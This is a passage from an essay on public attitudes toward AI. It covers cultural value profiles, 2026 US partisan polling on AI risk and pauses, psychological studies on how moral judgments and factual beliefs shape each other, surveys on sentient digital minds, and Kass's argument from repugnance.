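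| Profile | Share of the sample | Think AI is good for humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Secular people who are liberal about sex and family but trust institutions less | 9.3% | 62.2% |
| Religious traditionalists with good resources who join many associations | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| Mainstream religious people who are well connected to institutions | 12.7% | 60.6% |
| Highly secular, cosmopolitan liberals | 9.9% | 54.1% |
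| People hostile to immigrants and to other races and religions | 4.9% | 51.1% |
| Religious people who are strict about family morality | 8.8% | 49.1% |

Religious profiles are among both the most and the least favourable, and the most cosmopolitan liberals are less favourable than several groups of traditionalists. The most and least favourable profiles differ by only 13.1 percentage points. Differences between the profiles' averages account for 0.70% of the variation in people's answers, and the rest is among people with the same profile.

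A guessing game shows how little that is. Suppose you have to guess each person's answer. If you say "good" every time, you will be right about 57% of the time. Now suppose someone tells you each person's profile. You should change your guess only for the religious people who are strict about family morality, because theirs is the only profile in which most people answered "bad". For them, your accuracy rises from 49.1% to 50.9%. They make up 8.8% of the sample, so your overall accuracy improves by

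8.8% × 1.8 percentage points ≈ 0.16 percentage points

A real divide over values would look very different. If half the world held one set of values and 90% of them approved of AI, while only 10% of the other half did, knowing which half someone belonged to would let you guess their view of AI correctly 90% of the time. The difference between the halves would account for 64% of the variation in approval.

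The 0.70% figure understates how much values matter. People could answer only "good" or "bad", so those who were torn had to pick one almost at random. This adds variation that no profile could explain. The profiles also combine hundreds of survey items, many of which have little to do with AI, and a single belief can still divide people within a profile. Among the most cosmopolitan liberals, for example, a person one standard deviation more optimistic about science was about 17 percentage points more likely to consider AI good for humanity.

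The profiles are also somewhat arbitrary, because a slightly different method puts many people in different groups. But when the researchers rebuilt them with an equal number of people from each country, the profiles still accounted for at most about 1% of the variation. Values and social position have many modest connections with views of AI, without dividing people into those who welcome it and those who fear it, at least when the question is this general. A more specific question, such as one about AI priests, might well divide people more sharply by religion.

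### One value, different opinions

The same value also doesn't reliably influence people in the same direction everywhere, as a single divide would require. Flanders and Nungsari sorted the countries into three groups by their values. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, which form the most religious and traditional group, 65.7% of those who gave an opinion thought AI was good for humanity. The figure was 61.0% in a secular group that includes Canada, Japan, Sweden and the United States, and 57.3% in a mixed group that includes Kenya, Pakistan and Peru.

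The religious group was the most favourable even though its people were the least optimistic about science. In the secular countries, each standard deviation increase in optimism about science raised the chance of a favourable answer by about 14 points, compared with 8 points in the mixed group. The religious group showed no clear connection. The religious countries' high score may be partly due to more people there having never heard of AI and so giving no opinion.

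Both trust and distrust in institutions can lead people to support AI in government. One person may welcome it because she trusts officials to supervise it, and another because he thinks officials take bribes and a machine wouldn't. Flanders and Nungsari describe both possibilities, but the survey can't distinguish them because it had no question about what people wanted AI to replace. If both reasons are common, a politician can't infer what voters think about AI from how much they trust the state.

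Researchers therefore can't predict people's opinions of AI very well from a few facts about their culture. When Flanders and Nungsari trained a model on 23 countries and tested it on the remaining one, its average success rate on the same test fell to 65%. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco it was below 55%, little better than tossing a coin.

### Are national values moving apart?

If countries' values are diverging, agreement about AI might become harder with time. *Are the world's cultures growing apart?*, a press release from the publisher Springer Nature, describes a study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev. They analysed answers that more than 400,000 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. They found that values became more different across the world but more similar within regions. High-income Western countries in particular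 grew more distinct from the rest of the world.

The countries moved apart most on tolerance and self-expression. According to *World Value Drift*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the study, the three questions with the greatest divergence were whether homosexuality can be justified, whether euthanasia can be justified and how important it is for children to be obedient.

The values that have diverged most between the West and the rest of the world don't seem to be very important for opinions of AI, so disagreement about AI won't necessarily grow as well. Flanders and Nungsari measured how much freedom people would allow in sex, marriage and reproduction. More liberal people were somewhat more favourable to AI in the mixed group of countries, but there was no clear connection in the other two groups. Two countries can therefore diverge in their views on homosexuality for forty years and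 still have similar shares of people who think AI is good for humanity.

Jackson and Medvedev's data also end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and cover values in general rather than AI. Diverging values could matter more for some rules about AI than for others. Governments that disagree about homosexuality may struggle to agree on what a chatbot should tell teenagers about sex, even if they easily agree that it shouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

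### Polarization, sorting and hostility

Divergence between countries also differs from polarization within one country. People use "polarization" to mean at least three things, and AI could cause any one of them without the others.

Suppose 25 of 50 Democrats and 25 of 50 Republicans want to pause AI. Some years later, 45 of the Democrats and 5 of the Republicans want a pause. Political scientists call this change sorting. Half of the 100 people still want a pause, and nobody needs to have become more extreme, but a person's party now strongly predicts their opinion.

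Values or opinions polarize when people move further apart. Those who wanted a short pause might come to want a permanent ban, while those who wanted light regulation might come to want none. This could happen equally in both parties, which would deepen disagreement without sorting people by party.

Affective polarization is the hostility people feel towards the other party. It can be strong even when the two parties agree about most policies. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer". In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), for example, participants rated Republicans and Democrats from 0 (extremely cold or unfavourable) to 100 (extremely warm or favourable).

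Hostility toward the other party can also cause sorting. If a Republican dislikes Democrats and starts to think of a pause as a Democratic idea, he may turn against it without learning anything new about AI. His disagreement with Democrats would then come from group loyalty, not from a factual belief about AI or a moral value that bears on it.

### How far apart American voters are

Polls from September 2026 provide a fairly good test of whether Americans have divided by party on AI. By then, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development, while President Trump was playing down fears about the technology.

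*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes a poll of 2,064 adults that the research company Public First conducted for Politico. In it, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) gives the share of each party who consider AI's risks "very serious".

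The table compares the parties and also includes an earlier survey, which the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) ran in February and March. The Politico figures are for people who voted for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024, and the others are for Democrats and Republicans.

| Opinion | Poll | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov | 53% | 29% | 24 |
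| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI will have a negative effect on household utility costs | Annenberg | 45% | 29% | 16 |
| AI is good enough, so development should pause | Politico | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Development should continue because of the benefits | Politico | 28% | 40% | 12 |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico | 70% | 60% | 10 |

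Opinions about AI are somewhat sorted by party, with Democrats consistently more worried, but the split is much smaller than the 45 against 5 in the example above. More than half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. Slightly more Trump voters would pause development than continue it, though that difference could be due to chance.

The gap also depends heavily on the question. It is 24 points for "very serious" risks but only 10 for the destruction of humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports another of Politico's results, in which Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to choose "almost certain", the strongest answer available. That result doesn't fit the possible explanation that Republicans share the worry but express it less strongly.

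A more likely explanation is that "risks" covers many things besides extinction. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to expect AI to raise their electricity or water bills, and they care more about its effect on the environment. A Democrat who lives near a data centre could call AI's risks very serious without thinking about superintelligence.

### What both parties want

Democrats and Republicans agree on several goals for the government's handling of AI. In an AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation. On all three goals, the shares were similar among Democrats and Republicans.

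The parties differ more over other priorities. Democrats were more likely to stress environmental harm, and Republicans economic growth and competition with countries such as China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). People under 30 were also more concerned about the pace of AI than people over 60.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of American adults from the end of September, found even broader agreement on safety rules. Some 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were against. Republicans make up far more than 9% of adults, so most of them can't have been against the standards. 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

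People agree partly because the questions were general. Hardly anyone wants AI to escape human control, and two people who both say that human control is extremely important can still want different policies, such as a ban on superintelligence or an off switch. Agreement on standards that would slow development is more impressive because the question included that drawback, although it did not specify the standards.

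People who are worried about AI can also have different dangers in mind. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. On harm to humanity, 52% were more worried about people using AI to cause it, and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. Someone in the larger group might want strict limits on who can use the best systems, while someone in the smaller group might think such limits don't address the main danger.

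### Slowing down if China doesn't

Agreement weakens when a slowdown might help a rival. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Politico's respondents were split on whether the United States should slow down and risk falling behind other countries. Trump voters were especially keen to keep the lead. They are only a little less likely than Harris voters to believe that AI could destroy humanity, so part of their reluctance to pause seems to come from something other than doubt about that risk.

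People who think the risk is significant may still oppose a pause, either because of what they expect to happen or because of what they value. Suppose Gary and Ruth are Trump voters who both hold this position. Gary opposes an American pause because he believes China would carry on regardless and build something less safe, making a catastrophe more likely. Ruth opposes it because she wants the United States to remain the most powerful country, even if the race is dangerous. The poll records their answers identically, so it doesn't show which opponents are putting national strength ahead of safety.

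A pollster could distinguish Gary from Ruth by asking whether they would support a pause if China agreed to an equal one and inspectors could verify it. Gary should then support the pause. Ruth might still object, because a pause on both sides would end the chance of pulling further ahead. Until someone asks such a question, the split over China is poor evidence that the parties have different values.

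### Is the gap growing?

AI is becoming partisan only if the gap between the parties is growing, which is hard to establish because polls from different months ask different questions. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters around the beginning of March found that 26% had a favourable view of AI and 46% a negative one (The Washington Times, 2026). The Argument magazine polled 3,008 registered voters from late May to early June, and 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. In Politico's September poll, 37% called the risk significant or almost certain. The higher figure may reflect growing fear, or merely different wording and a sample that included people who weren't registered to vote.

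Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm. This was one of the few questions that pollsters repeated, and the results were little different from those in March. Because the question was about daily life, it could easily miss a rise in fear of catastrophe. The overall figure could also have stayed the same even if Democrats had become more worried and Republicans less.

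Neither party yet has a clear lead in public trust on AI. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. In July, 51% told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party's policies on AI. People can't easily follow their party's position when they don't know what it is or don't like it.

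Research that Flanders and Nungsari cite suggests that sorting is more likely when party leaders take clear and opposite sides. Trump has given Republicans a fairly clear signal by opposing a slowdown on the grounds that it might help China. He hadn't persuaded most of them by late September, when 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast and 67% of all adults disapproved of his handling of it. His opposition may still have had some effect, because the Republican figure might otherwise have been higher.

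Voters also have to care about an issue before it can divide them deeply. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their two most important issues. By October, however, data centres had become prominent in several major election campaigns. A dispute over who pays for electricity could lead voters to associate AI with one party, and they might then adopt that party's position on different questions, such as the risk of extinction.

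If the party gap grows, the best way to find out why is to interview the same people repeatedly. The Annenberg centre interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March, and 1,241 of them again in June and July. Interviews like these can show whether worried Republicans stopped worrying or left the party.

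## How values and factual beliefs shape each other, and whether evidence changes minds

People who think a use of AI is wrong usually also think it is dangerous and does little good. According to the practical view of public resistance, the factual beliefs came first, while according to the moral view, the moral judgment did. A single survey can't settle this, because both views predict the same answers. Researchers have to change either the moral judgment or the factual beliefs and see whether the other changes too.

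Most experiments on whether values can change factual beliefs concern older disputes, such as those over nuclear power and the death penalty. They provide good evidence that values can do so, but they don't show that this happens more often than the reverse.

### Liking a technology and judging its risks

Dangerous technologies tend to be useful, because people abandon those that are dangerous and useless. Yet people who think a technology is risky usually think it brings little benefit. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues suggested in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000) that both judgments come from the same feeling. Someone who likes mobile phones will rate their risks low and their benefits high without working out either. The researchers called this shortcut the affect heuristic, after the psychologists' word for a feeling that something is good or bad.

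In Finucane and colleagues' first experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars, cigarettes and chemical plants. About half had only about five seconds for each rating. The researchers expected these students to rely more on their feelings, which should make their ratings of risk and benefit more negatively correlated. The correlation for each item averaged −0.37 among students in a hurry and −0.12 among the rest. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 and 0.07. But the sample was very small, and when the researchers compared items within each student's ratings, the difference was much smaller (−0.45 against −0.33).

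In the second, more informative experiment, 213 American students read short passages about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each passage covered only risks or only benefits. Students who read a passage saying that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage mentioned no benefits.

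Individual students were less predictable than these averages suggest. A passage moved the rating it targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When it did, the other rating moved as the theory predicts in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31%, and moved the opposite way in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 Americans and Britons. The table shows how each kind of passage changed the rating it didn't mention.

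| What people read | Rating the passage didn't mention | Average change (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| The risks are high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risks are low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| The benefits are high | Risk | −0.62 |
| The benefits are low | Risk | −0.14 |

The first three results fit the affect heuristic, but the last doesn't, because learning that a technology is fairly useless should have made it seem more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may realize that useless technologies are seldom very risky, or that a lack of benefit doesn't arouse much feeling.

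They also point out that neither they nor the original researchers showed that feelings cause the effect. People may hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", or they may be reasoning. For example, someone who learns that nuclear plants rarely fail could infer that the engineers are competent, and that the plants therefore probably produce plenty of electricity too.

Views of AI show a similar pattern. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that 23.3% of people who strongly agreed that AI makes life easier were highly concerned about it becoming uncontrollable, compared with 63.9% of those who rejected its usefulness. An AI's usefulness has no obvious bearing on whether people can control it, and if anything, an AI that can do more should be harder to control. A plausible explanation is that people's overall feeling about AI shapes both answers. But this is a correlation,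 and it could have other causes. For example, people who think AI is mostly hype may also think its makers are careless.

### From "it's wrong" to "it doesn't work"

In 2013 the psychologists Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto published studies of how moral judgments affect factual beliefs. *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, describes a survey of more than 1,500 people about the death penalty, stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching teenagers about condoms. Participants first said how right or wrong each practice was regardless of its consequences, then estimated its costs and benefits.

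The more wrong people thought a practice was, the fewer benefits and the more harm they expected from it. This happened on all four issues, and few people saw any of them as a real dilemma. The same pattern appeared even in the philosophers' story about pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing several others. People who thought pushing him was wrong also thought that his body was less likely to stop the trolley and that he would feel more pain.

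These people may simply have been weighing consequences, and opposed the death penalty because they believed that it doesn't prevent crime. To rule this out, Liu and Ditto ran an experiment in which participants read an essay arguing that the death penalty was either morally right or morally wrong in itself. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other harm or benefit. The essays changed readers' factual beliefs as well as their moral views. Those who read that the death penalty was wrong became more likely to think that it kills innocent people and fails to prevent crime.

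If moral arguments about AI have the same effect, a sermon on the dignity of human work could lower a congregation's opinion of how well AI can do that work.

People may not regard it as a mistake to let their morals influence their factual beliefs. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing something the evidence didn't support. For example, they might think a person ought to believe in a friend's innocence. So an opponent of AI who learns that her morals have influenced her beliefs won't necessarily want to correct those beliefs.

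Other people can then reinforce the belief. *What is right is right*, by Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, attributes the factual divide between American conservatives and liberals to a process in which an issue takes on moral significance, people construct factual-sounding justifications for their judgments, and their social group then strengthens the resulting beliefs. A teacher might decide that AI tutors are morally wrong, conclude that they damage pupils' memories, and hear the same from colleagues until it seems like common knowledge.

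### Disliking the solution

People may also doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed solutions. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested this on American Republicans and Democrats. In the main experiment, as described in Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014), everyone read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, along with a proposed remedy. Among Republicans, 22% believed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the remedy was a carbon tax or other regulation, compared with 55% when it was a free-market one, such as green technology. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs.

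Liberals showed the same tendency on guns. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often violent burglaries happen when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

The gap between 22% and 55% is large, but each experiment had only 120 to 188 participants. Since Campbell and Kay compared two versions and two parties, each percentage probably comes from a few dozen people.

Someone could run the same experiment on AI. Half the participants would read that AI might cause human extinction and that governments should license its developers. The other half would read the same warning with a proposal for companies to compete to build safer systems. If people who dislike regulation believed the warning more when it came with the second proposal, some of their scepticism would come from their politics rather than from what they know about AI.

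*Motivated political reasoning* (Barron, Becker and Huck, 2021) reports a larger experiment that tested whether bringing people's values to mind changes their factual beliefs. The researchers surveyed 1,500 Americans on six issues, including migration and animal welfare, and paired a factual claim with a moral one for each issue. On migration, the factual claim was that all countries benefit from the free movement of labour, and the moral claim was that people should be free to move between countries. One group rated only the factual claims, while another rated the moral claims before the factual ones.

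On average, people who had seen the moral claims held almost the same beliefs as people who hadn't. But among those who had seen them, people on the left and right had each moved towards the average belief in their preferred party. This shift was nearly as large as the difference between left and right in the group that hadn't seen the claims. Anyone looking only at the overall average would have missed it, as in the nanotechnology experiment on cultural cognition.

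The researchers conclude that values shape beliefs, but they only made people think about their values, without changing those values. A question about migration may also remind Republicans of their party, in which case party loyalty could have changed their answers.

### Could this just be rational updating?

People who start with different beliefs can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose Ann and Ben both think there is a 50% chance that an AI company's new model is safe, and the company then announces that the model has passed every safety test.

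Ben trusts the company. He thinks there was an 80% chance that it would make this announcement if the model were safe, and a 20% chance if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, he should now think that the chance the model is safe is

(50% × 80%) ÷ (50% × 80% + 50% × 20%) = 80%

Ann thinks that companies with something to hide are keener to advertise their tests. She puts the two chances at 40% and 60%, so her answer is

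(50% × 40%) ÷ (50% × 40% + 50% × 60%) = 40%

The same announcement has made Ben more confident and Ann less confident because they have different factual beliefs about how companies behave, and neither has reasoned badly. Similarly, the AI experts who argued for two months and barely changed their minds may all have been responding sensibly to the evidence, given their different assumptions about how quickly the world changes.

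Evidence can therefore move people's beliefs further apart even if their values haven't distorted those beliefs, so a good test for distortion has to change something that carries no information about the facts. The studies above do this to varying degrees. Campbell and Kay's Republicans may have trusted the forecast less because they thought a text promoting a carbon tax came from a biased source. Liu and Ditto's essays contained no facts about crime, but a reader could take a persuasive essay as a sign that thoughtful people oppose the death penalty and probably have practical reasons as well. Barron and colleagues' result is the hardest to explain as rational updating, because a question about one's own values provides no new evidence about migration.

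### Telling people about AI

The ideal experiment on AI would give a random half of a sample information about risks, timelines or benefits, then measure what all the participants believe and which policies they support. The available studies each do only part of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that comparatively little work has examined how people change their minds about existential risk from AI after hearing structured arguments.

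One study polled 89 people who attended an event on AI risk at Harvard. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and they also agreed more strongly that reducing it should be a global priority, as we would expect if beliefs drive policy views. But the study had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical. The speakers may also have argued for both conclusions, which would make agreement with both rise even if neither affected the other.

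Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned headlines about extinction to readers, and the headlines slightly changed what readers believed. But they measured how readers rated AI's harms, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers wanted different laws.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports a third study, in which part of a survey varied one fact and measured support. AI researchers and members of the public imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. Some read that the project had safeguards, others that it had none, and a third group read nothing about safeguards. AI researchers supported the project far less when it lacked safeguards. Evidently, many of them would oppose such an AI in some circumstances but not others. The result doesn't show whether real news would change their minds, because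 respondents only had to imagine the facts, not believe them.

Future experiments may well find that information changes beliefs but not policy support. That wouldn't show that people's policy views rest on values. For people with Ann and Ben's stakes, a slowdown is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. If a report raises everyone's estimate of that reduction by 1 point, only people who started between 1 and 2 change sides. A person who goes from 3 to 4 already supported the slowdown, and one who goes from 0.5 to 1.5 still opposes it. If few people started between 1 and 2, support will hardly move, even though it depends entirely on a factual belief.

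Some policies are also already so popular that support for them has little room to grow. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, 93.4% of people who thought current rules weren't strict enough wanted specific legal requirements for AI, but so did 72.9% of those who thought the rules were too strict. Researchers would learn more by asking about policies with a clear downside, such as a two-year delay to new medicines.

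The order of the questions also matters. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment on regulation, begins by asking people how risky and predictable AI is and whether it requires regulation. Asking this first lets researchers check whether people who are worried about AI and people who aren't react in opposite ways. But Barron and colleagues' results suggest that opening questions can shift later answers, so ideally a random part of the sample would skip them.

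### A test case: digital minds

Most people don't worry about a chatbot's feelings. They may doubt that it has any, which is a factual belief. Or they may think a machine matters less than a living creature even if it feels just as much, which is a value. Psychologists call this second attitude substratism, a prejudice about the material, or substrate, that a mind is made of.

The best baseline is the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of American adults. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) report its main waves from 2021 and 2023 and a supplementary 2023 wave, with 3,500 people in total. They define sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. In 2023, 18.8% of people thought that some existing AI was sentient, 42.2% thought that none was, and 39.0% weren't sure.

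The survey put some statements to one sample about AIs in general and to another about sentient AIs.

| Statement | Agree about all AIs | Agree about sentient AIs |
|---|---|---|
| They deserve to be treated with respect | 55.7% | 71.1% |
| Damaging them without their consent is wrong | 46.2% | 65.1% |
| Reprogramming them without their consent is wrong | 29.7% | 45.2% |
| I support campaigns against their exploitation | 53.0% | 55.8% |
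| I support granting them legal rights | 26.8% | 37.7% |

The word "sentient" raises agreement by 11 to 19 points on four of these five statements. It should make no difference if people care only about what a mind is made of, so doubt about whether AIs are sentient explains some of the lack of concern. The two samples come from separate survey waves, though, and the supplementary wave asked more about the dangers of AI, which may have made its respondents less sympathetic.

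Most people still don't support legal rights for sentient AI. They may be prejudiced against minds that aren't biological (substratism), doubt that the AI they are asked about is sentient, or be afraid of it. In the main 2023 survey wave, 61.5% of respondents wanted to ban the development of sentient AI. A person can think that such a being would deserve respect and still not want anyone to create it.

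ChatGPT came out between the survey's two main waves, in 2021 and 2023, and over that period people began to see more of a mind in AI. Their average rating of its capacity for feelings rose from 33.7 to 36.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their moral concern for particular kinds of AI, such as companion robots and personal assistants, also rose. But their views on how to treat AIs described as sentient didn't change significantly, and support for giving such AIs legal rights went from 37.2% to 37.7%.

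People's view of what a sentient AI deserves stayed the same, while their concern for actual AIs grew as they attributed more feeling to them. This is roughly what we should expect if factual beliefs were driving moral concern. However, the increases were small, and different people took part each year. Growing fondness for AI could also have raised the ratings of both feeling and concern.

Pauketat and Anthis (2022) surveyed 300 Americans for *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*. They found that substratism, or prejudice based on what a mind is made of, was among the strongest predictors of how much moral consideration people gave to AIs, along with being a science fiction fan and feeling positive emotions towards AIs. But someone who is convinced that silicon can't feel will say that silicon minds matter less, and her answer would look like prejudice even though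 it rests on a belief about what machines can do.

### How to tell doubt from prejudice

One online experiment looked at this question more directly. Researchers asked 400 Americans to imagine digital humans, which are complete computer simulations of people's brains and bodies, and told them the simulations would suffer exactly as biological humans do. Participants rated digital humans and chimpanzees on a scale where 100 means the same as a typical human.

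| Average rating before the conversation | Chimpanzees | Digital humans |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to suffer | 87.3 | 53.7 |
| Intelligence | 57.2 | 76.6 |
| How bad it is to harm one | 83.9 | 44.4 |

Participants clearly didn't accept the description. If they had, they would have rated digital humans' capacity to suffer at 100. Asking people to suppose that an AI therapist is flawless raises the same problem, and these ratings show how serious it can be.

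The researchers concluded that doubt about digital suffering was the main reason for the low concern. Their figures allow a rough check. Each extra point of perceived capacity to suffer went with 0.65 extra points on the harm rating, and each extra point of intelligence with 0.12. Digital humans scored 33.6 points lower than chimpanzees on suffering, which would make harming them seem about 22 points less bad. They scored 19.4 points higher on intelligence, which would add back about 2 points. The actual gap in the harm ratings was 39.5 points, so the part left over is

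39.5 − 22 + 2 ≈ 20 points

Doubt about suffering can therefore explain slightly more than half of the gap. The rest could be substratism. It could also arise because chimpanzees are real and digital humans aren't, or because people's ratings of suffering only roughly measure what they believe, which would make the 0.65 too low.

Participants then had a short conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. With half of them, it argued that harming a digital human was as bad as harming a biological one. Their average harm rating for digital humans rose from 44.4 to 56.9, and their rating of digital humans' capacity to suffer rose from 53.7 to 63.7. The other half discussed chimpanzees, and their harm rating for chimpanzees, which started much higher, rose by less than 4 points.

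The new belief about suffering seems to have produced the new concern. But GPT-4o was arguing for a moral conclusion, so some people may have accepted the conclusion first and adjusted their belief to match, like the readers of Liu and Ditto's essays. The researchers also showed participants their earlier answers and invited changes, and some participants may have made them to be obliging.

A better experiment would vary what the creature is made of separately from the evidence that it feels pain. Participants would read about one of four creatures, either biological or digital, with good evidence either that it feels pain or that it doesn't. If people care less about digital creatures only because they doubt that those creatures feel pain, they should care equally about a biological and a digital creature they think equally likely to feel it. If they still care less about the digital one,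 they are prejudiced against it.

It is hard to make people's beliefs about the two creatures equal. Researchers could compare only participants who are sure that their creature feels pain, but people who believe this about a machine are probably fonder of machines than most, so prejudice would look rarer than it is. Researchers could instead describe a creature's behaviour without saying what it is made of, then ask participants how likely it is to feel pain and how much it matters. They would then tell a randomly chosen half that the creature runs on computer chips, and ask everyone both questions again. If concern falls while belief in its pain stays the same, only the material can explain the fall.

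### Values first, beliefs first or trust behind both

The same logic applies to other disputes about AI. Suppose people who think AI companions are morally wrong also think the companions make users lonelier. There are three simple explanations, and each predicts a different pattern.

| Test | Beliefs drive values | Values drive beliefs | Trust drives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convince people that companions reduce loneliness, without any moral argument | They object less | They object as much as before | They object as much as before |
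| Convince people that companions are morally acceptable, without any new facts | Their belief about loneliness stays the same | They come to expect less loneliness | Their belief about loneliness stays the same |
| Compare people who trust AI companies equally | Objection and belief still go together | Objection and belief still go together | Objection and belief no longer go together |

The first two tests work only if people really are convinced.

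Trust may shape both factual beliefs and moral judgments about AI, because most people can't inspect an AI system and have to rely on what others tell them. Someone who distrusts AI companies may believe that their products do harm and also condemn the companies for selling them. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that Americans' concern about AI varied with their trust in science, whether they had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and whether they preferred precaution to unrestricted innovation. That last preference is largely a value, so values as well as trust may have influenced their concern.

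Surveys can easily misjudge how much trust matters. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses the supplementary AIMS data to examine how trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it. As with disgust at modified food, if distrust makes people see more risk, an analysis that holds perceived risk constant will miss part of trust's influence. An experiment could avoid this by having a random half of participants read a true story about an AI company that cheated its suppliers, with nothing in it about whether AI companions cause loneliness. If the readers became more worried about loneliness and more opposed to the companions than the other participants, trust would be affecting both.

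The three explanations can all be partly true. Liu and Ditto's essays show that values influence beliefs, and the AIMS results suggest that beliefs also influence values. For example, a person may read about a teenager harmed by a chatbot and decide that such products are wrong. That judgment may then make her readily believe the next bad report, even if it is false.

To learn whether beliefs or values come first, researchers would need to interview the same people several times, including before and after a widely reported AI incident. If beliefs come first, people who become more worried should later start to see AI as a moral issue. If values come first, worry should grow most after the incident among people who already condemned AI. Those people might also just have followed the news most closely, so the interviewers would have to ask about that too.

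## Whether moral intuitions should carry weight in AI policy

Researchers could find the cause of every objection to AI and still not know which objections were right. Nadia felt at once that a chatbot shouldn't have written her uncle's eulogy. Psychologists can investigate why she felt this, but even an unflattering explanation won't show whether she was wrong. Josh May and three co-authors suspect many of AI's critics of rationalizing, but they accept that this doesn't refute the critics' arguments. Thinking it did would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of where it came from.

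They therefore check the arguments themselves. By their figures, producing a hamburger takes as much water as about 200,000 chatbot queries. An illustrator who says she avoids chatbots to save water is making a poor argument, whether or not she is really worried about her income.

The origin of an objection matters more when the only evidence for it is a feeling. A witness who says he saw the defendant run away is offering his eyesight as evidence, so it matters if he wasn't wearing his glasses. Similarly, if Nadia can say only that the eulogy felt wrong, we need to know whether feelings like hers are a reliable sign that something is wrong.

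### Kass's case for repugnance

The bioethicist Leon Kass (1998) argues in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* that moral intuitions should sometimes carry weight in policy. He wrote the essay after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, and he wanted a ban on cloning humans.

1. People with very different outlooks, including both believers and atheists, find human cloning repugnant.
2. Some acts are plainly wrong even though nobody can give an argument that does justice to the horror of them. Kass's examples include mutilating a corpse and incest between a father and daughter, even if she consents.
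3. Repugnance can therefore detect wrongs that reason can't fully explain.
4. Repugnance at cloning is a case of this. People feel it because they sense a violation of things they rightly hold dear, and not because cloning is new or strange.
5. Widespread repugnance is thus evidence of a wrong, and anyone who dismisses it as timidity or superstition has to prove their case.

Kass admits that "revulsion is not an argument", and he also gives ordinary reasons to oppose cloning. For example, it would be an experiment on a child who couldn't consent, and people would always compare that child with the original. But he would object even if clones were healthy and happy, because he thinks manufacturing children is dehumanizing "no matter how good the product". Dev says much the same about AI.

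The second step is weaker than it looks. Kass's examples also include rape and murder, and it isn't hard to explain why those are wrong. Even in the incest case, a father's power over his daughter is a good reason to doubt her consent.

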